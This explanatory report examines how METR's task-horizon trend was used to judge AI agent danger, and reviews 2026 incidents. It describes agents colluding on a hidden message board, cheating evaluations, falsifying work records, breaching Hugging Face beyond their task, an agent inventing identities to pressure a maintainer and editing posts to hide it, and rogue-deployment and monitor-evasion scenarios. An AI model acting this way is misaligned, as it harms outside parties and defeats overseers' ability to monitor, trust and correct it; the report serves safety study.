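METR's suite contains tasks of this kind. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the 2025 analysis had only six tasks lasting two to four hours, mostly cybersecurity capture-the-flag contests. It concludes that a developer could lengthen a model's measured horizon by training it on such contests. This would make the horizon a worse measure of general ability, because the model might not improve at anything else. It matters much less for a forecast of network intrusion, because the training would improve the skill the plan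 requires.

The correction for messiness should therefore differ between the parts of a plan. There is little reason to shorten METR's horizon for the technical part of an exfiltration from a poorly monitored network, and the cyber results suggest that the horizon may be too short. If the same agent has to get past a monitor and an alert security team, the thirtyfold gap found in office work is not a reliable guide, because the people involved in that work were helping.

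Sabotage falls in between. An agent can check whether its altered safety test still runs, but not whether a reviewer will find the change odd. In rogue replication, the agent could verify each payment and each new machine, but the people looking for it would keep changing the conditions. A takeover would provoke more opposition as it became visible, so the hardest part would come last. METR and OpenAI haven't measured anything that resembles that part.

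## How have evaluators used the trend to judge danger, and did their forecasts hold?

Evaluators have mostly used the trend to argue that agents were not yet dangerous, rather than to predict when they would become so. In the best-documented case, METR forecast in November 2025 that OpenAI's agents would stay below a 20-hour horizon for six months. They probably stayed below it on METR's own suite, although Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview may have passed 20 hours in the same period. Horizons have since grown too long to support the argument that agents are not yet dangerous, so METR and Anthropic now rely more on evidence about what agents are inclined to do and whether safeguards would stop them.

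### How did METR get from a horizon to "low risk"?

METR made the forecast while assessing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. The model's 50% horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. That estimate was slightly longer than GPT-5's horizon and fitted the existing trend. METR was more concerned with what OpenAI might build next than with this model, because agents working inside a company can cause harm before the public has access to them.

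METR estimated how far OpenAI's models could advance in six months using a bootstrap, which repeats an analysis on many random resamples of the data to show how much the result could vary. Each resample gave a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a growth rate for OpenAI's models. METR extended the horizon forward at that rate, starting 60 days before the model's release in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile, which only one resample in 40 exceeded, as the worst case. For April 2026, this was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes.

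To grow from 2 hours 42 minutes to the worst case, the horizon would have to double 2.3 times, or once every three months between late September and April. If the model's true horizon was at the top of its confidence interval, 1.2 doublings would be enough. METR was considering doubling times of seven and four months. The central estimate would have reached about 5 hours 24 minutes by April at the seven-month rate and about 9 hours at the four-month rate.

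METR then added a margin, which gave a ceiling of 20 hours. It believed most extrapolations from the same data would fall below this, and confidential information from OpenAI made it more confident in the ceiling. METR assumed there would be no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing power.

METR treated 20 hours as a generous estimate of what agents could do outside tests, because earlier agents had usually done worse in real settings than on benchmarks. It then considered rogue replication and speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, the two abilities it regards as precursors of a takeover.

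For the research speed-up, METR argued that reviewing, correcting and understanding an agent's code often takes a person more than 10% of the time they would need to write it themselves. If checking takes 10% of that time, the work can go at most ten times as fast, even if the agent writes the code instantly. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require agents whose work needs almost no checking, but METR expected agents to still fail more than a fifth of day-long test tasks. Its earlier study of experienced open-source developers had also found little or no productivity gain from AI, when the best agents had horizons of about an hour.

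METR expected these agents to be too unreliable to carry out rogue replication against real opposition. It left sabotage out of the assessment because it had found it hard to define, but it still checked whether the model might have tampered with the evidence the assessment used. An upper limit on the model's time horizon would not have given reassurance about such short acts anyway.

The ceiling also depended on how METR scored the tests. Counting successful cheating as success and dropping seven faulty tasks would have raised the horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper confidence limit of 17.4 hours. METR considered even this result far from concerning. But at a four-month doubling time, the horizon would have grown to nearly 18 hours by April, and a worst case calculated from this higher start would probably have passed 20 hours.

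Parts of the argument relied on statements from OpenAI that METR did not independently verify. For example, OpenAI told METR that it had not trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning and did not rely on the model for critical safety work. OpenAI also had the right to approve the published text.

### Did the forecast hold?

The table compares the worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes with METR's later measurements.

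| Developer | Model | 50% horizon | Compared with the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, released December 2025 | About 6 h | Well below |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, released February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | Below, though its confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 h |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, early version, March 2026 | At least 16 h | Above |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, measured June 2026 | 11.3 h if cheating counts as failure | Below, but far above on the other two scorings |

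The figure for GPT-5.2 comes from Lee, who estimates that Opus 4.6 has twice that model's horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol is a test of METR's allowance for internal models. If OpenAI was using it internally 60 days before METR published its June evaluation, OpenAI had the model in late April, as the forecast period was ending. Under METR's usual rule that cheating counts as failure, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours, which would have been below the worst case. Counting cheating as success raised the horizon to over 270 hours, whereas in November it had added only about an hour to the estimate. The forecast therefore held only under the usual rule.

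The growth rate is more informative than the fact that the worst-case forecast held. A forecast set at the 97.5th percentile should hold 39 times out of 40, and even a poor forecaster would usually be right with a margin that wide. OpenAI's best measured horizon rose from about three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 11.3 hours in late June 2026, doubling roughly every five and a half months, which is between the two rates METR had considered.

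The task horizons of Anthropic's models grew faster. METR had fitted its growth rates to OpenAI's models, so Mythos Preview does not formally count against the forecast. But the danger of rogue replication doesn't depend on which company trained the agent. If the forecast's worst case is applied to every company's models, at least one had exceeded it by March.

A change in the task suite makes even that comparison uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that moving to the new suite raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon shifted by a similar amount, the worst case would be 15 to 21 hours on the new suite. GPT-5.2 is still well below that range, but the 16-hour minimum for Mythos Preview no longer clearly exceeds the worst case.

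#### Was 20 hours the right ceiling?

METR's old suite could not have shown that an agent's horizon had passed 20 hours. To find the suite's limit, METR imagined an agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. That agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. The new suite is also unreliable above 16 hours, so the measurement for Mythos Preview is equally consistent with a horizon just below 16 hours and one far above it.

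METR had listed some tasks that it expected agents would still fail more than half the time. One was to rebuild the functions of a Flash video game by interacting with it, which METR thought would take an expert more than 20 hours. By June 2026, METR reported that agents could do very similar work on MirrorCode, a benchmark it developed with Epoch AI. They could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, in cases that would take people weeks. These results show that agents can go far beyond their measured horizon when a task suits them, in this case because they can keep comparing their work with the original program. They do not refute the forecast, which concerned average performance across METR's suite.

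#### Was METR right about what a 20-hour horizon allows?

METR set the 20-hour boundary by judgement, so even a perfectly accurate forecast could not confirm that agents with shorter time horizons were harmless. The absence of a catastrophe over six months is weak support for the boundary.

Later evidence partly tests the research speed-up. By autumn 2026 the best public agent had a horizon of about 40 hours, twice the 20-hour ceiling, and METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Infobae reports that in informal Slack polls, employees put their own speed-up at as much as twelvefold. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because making individuals faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Faster model improvement and faster researchers are different measures, but the results suggest that agents with a 20-hour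 horizon speed up research by much less than tenfold.

A tenfold speed-up may have been too high a bar, though. Zvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Earlier in the year, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had also faulted Anthropic's assessment of the same danger for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before it automates all of it. METR's November 2025 conclusion has a similar gap, because it ruled out a tenfold speed-up but not a smaller one that could still bring dangerous models years sooner.

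### How did Anthropic's argument change as horizons grew?

Anthropic made a similar argument about sabotage in a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two models it released in 2025. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and gave three reasons. The models were unreliable at complex tasks, especially those requiring "more than tens of minutes of autonomous action". They could not reliably hide their reasoning or cover their tracks on such tasks. They were also unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

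METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with the first reason, with a reservation. METR thought Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with a very expensive scaffold, such as one that took a vote among 1,000 attempts. METR wasn't worried, because such a scaffold would be impractical and reliable hour-long work would still be "far below" the ability that sabotage requires.

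That last judgement is hard to reconcile with another part of the review. METR noted that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of two kinds of sabotage, undermining safety research and poisoning the training data of future models. It added that without precautions, current systems might conceivably already be capable of such sabotage. If nobody knew how much work the sabotage took, there was little basis for calling an hour far too short. The judgement is more convincing for exfiltration followed by independent operation, which Anthropic also considered.

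METR also suggested expressing the second reason as the length of the longest task an agent could complete while hiding what it was doing. This concealed-work horizon would be much better than the ordinary horizon for comparison with a harmful plan. METR also recommended that Anthropic find ways to put upper bounds on the abilities of models that can do tasks of tens or hundreds of hours.

#### From hours to days

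Anthropic needed those methods within months. Its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 described a model that could do many tasks that take a specialist hours, though not fully reliably. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy, so the company could no longer use them to show that the model fell short of the threshold for stronger safeguards. In one test, the model sped up graphics-processor code 427-fold, exceeding the 300-fold threshold that Anthropic had set to represent 40 hours of expert work.

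Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None thought that three months of better tools would enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher. They said it still had trouble managing ambiguous week-long tasks and judging the organisation's priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic acknowledged that its case was weaker than for any previous model. METR pointed out that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

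In February, Anthropic still used task length when it argued that causing a catastrophe through autonomous replication would take more long-term agency than Opus 4.6 had shown. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage assessment in March and used its own measurement of the model's task horizon as part of its evidence.

That limit had lost most of its importance by April. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview could do many tasks that take a specialist "hours or days" and had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions the company was considering. Anthropic now divided the risk into the chance that the model would attempt such an action and the chance that the attempt would get past monitoring and security. It assessed the model's ability to reason without revealing its reasoning, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively. It dropped the earlier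 section on the limits of long software tasks. Anthropic judged the risk very low, but higher than for previous models.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-focused commentary on the company's report, says Anthropic kept the risk from automated research at "low" but was noticeably less confident in that rating because its best task-based tests had saturated.

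Evidence about a model's inclinations is harder to trust than evidence about its abilities. A model cannot fake the ability to do week-long work, but one with harmful goals might behave well whenever it recognises a test. In its 2025 review, METR thought that Anthropic underestimated this problem, which was less worrying then because the model's abilities were limited. As those limits disappear, the case for safety depends more on whether the tests of inclination are sound.

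### What did METR conclude about rogue deployments?

METR's own methods changed in the same direction. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. The report assessed whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment inside their own company.

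METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

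The abilities behind this conclusion were very uneven. METR reported that when progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary's actions. METR also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

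These findings do not contradict the November forecast, because starting a few unauthorised agents on a company's own machines is much easier than surviving outside the company. But a ceiling chosen for one harmful plan doesn't show that agents can't carry out an easier one. In early 2026, the main obstacle to a larger rogue deployment was the agents' lack of stealth and strategy, which METR's software horizon doesn't measure.

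The companies had less control over this assessment than OpenAI had over the November one. They could not veto publication, but they could redact their own non-public information or withdraw without any announcement. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the risk.

### How does ruling danger out differ from dating it?

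An evaluator can be fairly confident in ruling out a harmful plan for now if a high estimate of agents' horizon is still well below a low estimate of the plan's length. The evaluator doesn't need to know either number precisely, or whether an agent would want to carry out the plan. Predicting when the plan will become a danger, however, requires good central estimates of both numbers and of the growth rate, as well as evidence about motives and safeguards.

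The same error can therefore strengthen one argument and weaken the other. If Naam is right about the gap between benchmarks and real work, METR's low-risk conclusion in 2025 was safer than it looked, but dates calculated from the same trend are too early. The opposite may be true for network intrusion. If agents are better at it than METR's software horizon implies, 20 hours was not a true upper limit for that work.

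For a plan that takes one working month, the forecast date can vary by 22 months depending on the assumptions. A 40-hour horizon in September 2026 and a 3.6-month doubling time give a central date of April 2027. An evaluator trying to rule the plan out should allow for a horizon 2.3 times as long, which uncertainty in human task times permits, and for a 60-day lead in internal models. These allowances bring the date forward to October 2026. Someone who wanted to be reasonably sure that agents had reached the required length might instead assume a horizon 2.3 times shorter and a seven-month doubling time, which gives August 2028.

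Only the October date matters for ruling the plan out, and that date has passed. Evaluators can no longer exclude the plan based on task length alone, though this doesn't mean that agents became able to carry it out in October.

The 60-day allowance may be too short. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that one of the models Anthropic described in August was somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 model and would remain for internal use only. When a developer never releases its best model, no release date limits how long that model stays ahead of the public ones. If the internal lead had been just over three months instead of two, the evaluator could not have ruled out the one-month plan even in September.

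## What do the unauthorised actions of agents in 2026 show about the forecast?

The unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026 are consistent with the forecast for short harmful plans but provide little evidence about long ones. In the most serious case, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems within a day. The attack probably didn't require a longer time horizon than METR had already measured. But the forecast dates assume that a single agent has to carry out the whole plan and that serious damage requires a plan to cause it, and the incidents weaken both assumptions.

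The table compares three groups of incidents. It draws on OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report*.

| | Attack on Hugging Face | Breaches by Anthropic's models | AISI's cyber tests |
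|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 8–13 July 2026, including preparation | Several runs, the earliest in April 2026 | 25–28 July 2026 |
| Agents involved | About 700, out of 1,200 in contact with one another | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| Apparent aim | A passing score on test tasks, many of them impossible | Finding a hidden piece of text | Solving a simulated network |
| Result | Administrator-level access to parts of the company's systems | Access to three organisations' systems | 19 unauthorised actions, the most serious of which failed |
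| Nearest 50% horizon from METR | GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 h, 71 h or over 270 h | Claude Mythos Preview: at least 16 h | The same two measurements |

These horizons are only approximate guides. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model, which METR's investigators could not run because OpenAI had closed off access to it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable to it in scale. Most of the actions in AISI's tests came from Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview.

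### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the weakness. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

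Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July some of them began leaving notes for others in a service that OpenAI provided for downloading software. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted over a thousand messages. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, and could have had a perfect score by handing in those answers. But they wrongly expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and reject answers obtained this way, so they spent the next few days trying to deceive a check that did not exist.

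This mistake led to the attack. METR found that the agents mainly hoped to use Hugging Face's private data to learn how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. About 19 hours later, the same agent extracted private data from the company's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join the attack.

Another agent ran the first command on one of Hugging Face's servers at about 16:00 on 11 July. In under 13 hours, the agents went from that server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By the end, they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over the weekend. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according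 to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously, and all 11 main coordinators were gone by early that morning. METR suspects that an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI writes that the agents' collective "successfully completed its objectives". The agents did break in, but they did not achieve the purpose of the break-in. During the period METR studied, they never found a general way to fool the scorer.

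### Did the attack need a longer horizon than any agent had?

About 19 hours passed between the first leak of private data in the attack and administrator-level access. If agents work five times as fast as people, the longest chain of dependent steps in that stage would take a person at most about 100 hours. On METR's curve, with the slope of 0.79 used earlier, an agent with an 11.3-hour horizon has a 15% chance of completing a 100-hour task. With a 71-hour horizon, the chance is 43%.

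The chain of steps that worked was probably shorter than 19 hours, because agents spent some of that time on dead ends. So a single agent with GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon could have managed this stage, though any given attempt would probably have failed. Hundreds of agents were trying different approaches, so it isn't very surprising that some got through.

The total work was much larger. If all 700 agents worked from the first command until the mass shutdown about nine hours later, they put in roughly 6,600 agent-hours. Even if they worked no faster than people, that is more than three working years for one person. A forecaster who took that total as the plan length would have concluded that agents were far from able to carry out the attack.

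GPT-5.6 Sol's results on AISI's hardened range, "Zero Energy", are a reason for doubt. Working alone, the model failed every time, yet agents mostly of similar size got deep into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face may have been easier to enter than the range, the internal model may have been much better at this work than GPT-5.6 Sol, or the agents may have succeeded because they cooperated. One attack is not enough evidence to tell which of these explanations is right.

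### What did working together add?

METR concludes that the agents reached several milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, a run ends when the agent submits its answer, so a lone agent never sees what the scorer does next. Agents nearing the end of their budgets arranged for others to receive that information after their own runs ended. Some also ran experiments likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the group.

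The agents also handed work to each other. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with a larger budget, which then organised hundreds of others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled, nine had received work that traced back to this organiser. The group could therefore attempt plans longer than any single agent's task horizon.

However, sharing work didn't fix the group's judgement. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past a check that OpenAI had never installed, and the message board helped spread the false belief that it existed. Coordination sometimes failed too. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered.

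METR cannot say how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and over a thousand very long transcripts to review, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

GPT-6 Astra, available from September, later succeeded on "Zero Energy" without the help of hundreds of other agents, which suggests that the benefit of cooperation was limited. If the Hugging Face attack was about as hard as "Zero Energy", cooperation made agents capable of it only a few months earlier. The gain could be much larger for a plan that is easier to divide among agents.

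### Harm without a long plan

The forecast assumes that agents cause harm only when they set out to, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in. They expected it to help the group's research into cheating.

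The attack on Hugging Face was not sabotage of the agents' own developer, exfiltration of model weights, rogue replication or takeover. The agents' actions against OpenAI come closer, because they sabotaged an evaluation by tampering with a test and with the records of their own work. Their reasoning suggests, though, that they wanted to deceive the scorer and not people. METR found falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small trials.

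Anthropic's incidents involved even less planning. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left a connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model carried on after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

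Anthropic says that the models used basic techniques and that it saw no evidence that any of them was pursuing its own goal. Six of the 141,006 runs were harmful, or about one in 23,500. A developer who ran a few hundred such tests would almost certainly see no harmful runs, while one who ran a million under the same conditions would expect about 43. Damage of this kind therefore depends on how many agents are running and what each can access, as well as on their time horizons.

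#### Attempts that fail

The agents in AISI's tests achieved much less, but their behaviour was more deceptive. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent showing sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without being specifically told to deceive.

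This is a rare observation of agents attempting persuasion. The attempt failed, and the agent also judged people poorly in other ways. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in its research. AISI found no harm, but says that several cases came close to success and that the outcome depended on human vigilance.

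A plan can also do harm without reaching its goal. The agents at Hugging Face did not reach theirs, yet the company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. Suppose a plan takes one working month (167 hours) but starts doing damage after 20 hours of work. The horizon passes 20 hours about three doublings before it passes 167 hours, so at 3.6 months per doubling, the damage becomes possible about 11 months before the forecast date for the whole plan.

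Failed attempts can help later ones too. In AISI's tests, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. At OpenAI, agents running on a different internal model found material left over from the July attack and used it to regain administrator access to one of the company's systems. A calculation that assumes every retry starts from the same position can therefore underestimate the chance of eventual success.

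### Do the incidents leave the forecast for long plans untouched?

There is a good case that the forecast still holds despite these incidents. The developers and AISI had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. In later experiments, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when run with the instructions and software its customers get. The Anthropic and AISI incidents were by-products of self-contained test tasks, and even the Hugging Face break-in was plausible given the time horizons METR had measured. METR's low-risk finding of November 2025 also still holds, since it covered OpenAI's models only until April 2026.

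The agents also did badly once somebody opposed them. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some mistook the error messages for signs of maintenance or an overloaded service and decided to wait. An agent that cannot tell a defender's response from a technical fault is far from able to run a campaign against people trying to stop it. None of the incidents involved agents pursuing sabotage or takeover for weeks.

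This reading is right about the length of the plans, but it gives too little weight to the missing safeguards. OpenAI was running an unreleased model without them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents getting unauthorised internet access. When an alert in June led investigators to the agents' message board, the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July, the company discovered that agents had taken over the software-download service, and it restarted cyber tests two days later.

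OpenAI next noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. The company says the monitoring it has since introduced would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI designed this monitoring after learning what to look for. The delay is evidence for forecasters that weeks can pass between an agent becoming able to do harm and its developer becoming able to stop it.

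The behaviour also lasted much longer than any one agent. OpenAI replaced the compromised service on 6 July, which erased the old message board, but agents were communicating again within a day of the tests restarting. The company traces the habit to training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels and breaking out of their assigned limits. Short-lived agents with the same habit can produce months of unauthorised activity without anyone planning it. A sabotage campaign could work in the same way if training had made agents inclined to sabotage, but these agents' habit was cheating on tests.

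OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they could reason for longer. If this holds elsewhere, giving agents longer tasks could lead them to overstep their limits more often as well as accomplish more. Forecasters who estimate ability and inclination separately would then have to allow for the two rising together. Better training could offset this. The newest of Anthropic's three models was the only one that stopped when it recognised a real target, though Anthropic warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

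Repairing the impossible tasks would probably reduce unauthorised actions, but AISI found that some agents overstepped their limits even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. We still don't know how far agents would go for a more harmful aim. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is the most important question for forecasting sabotage or takeover.
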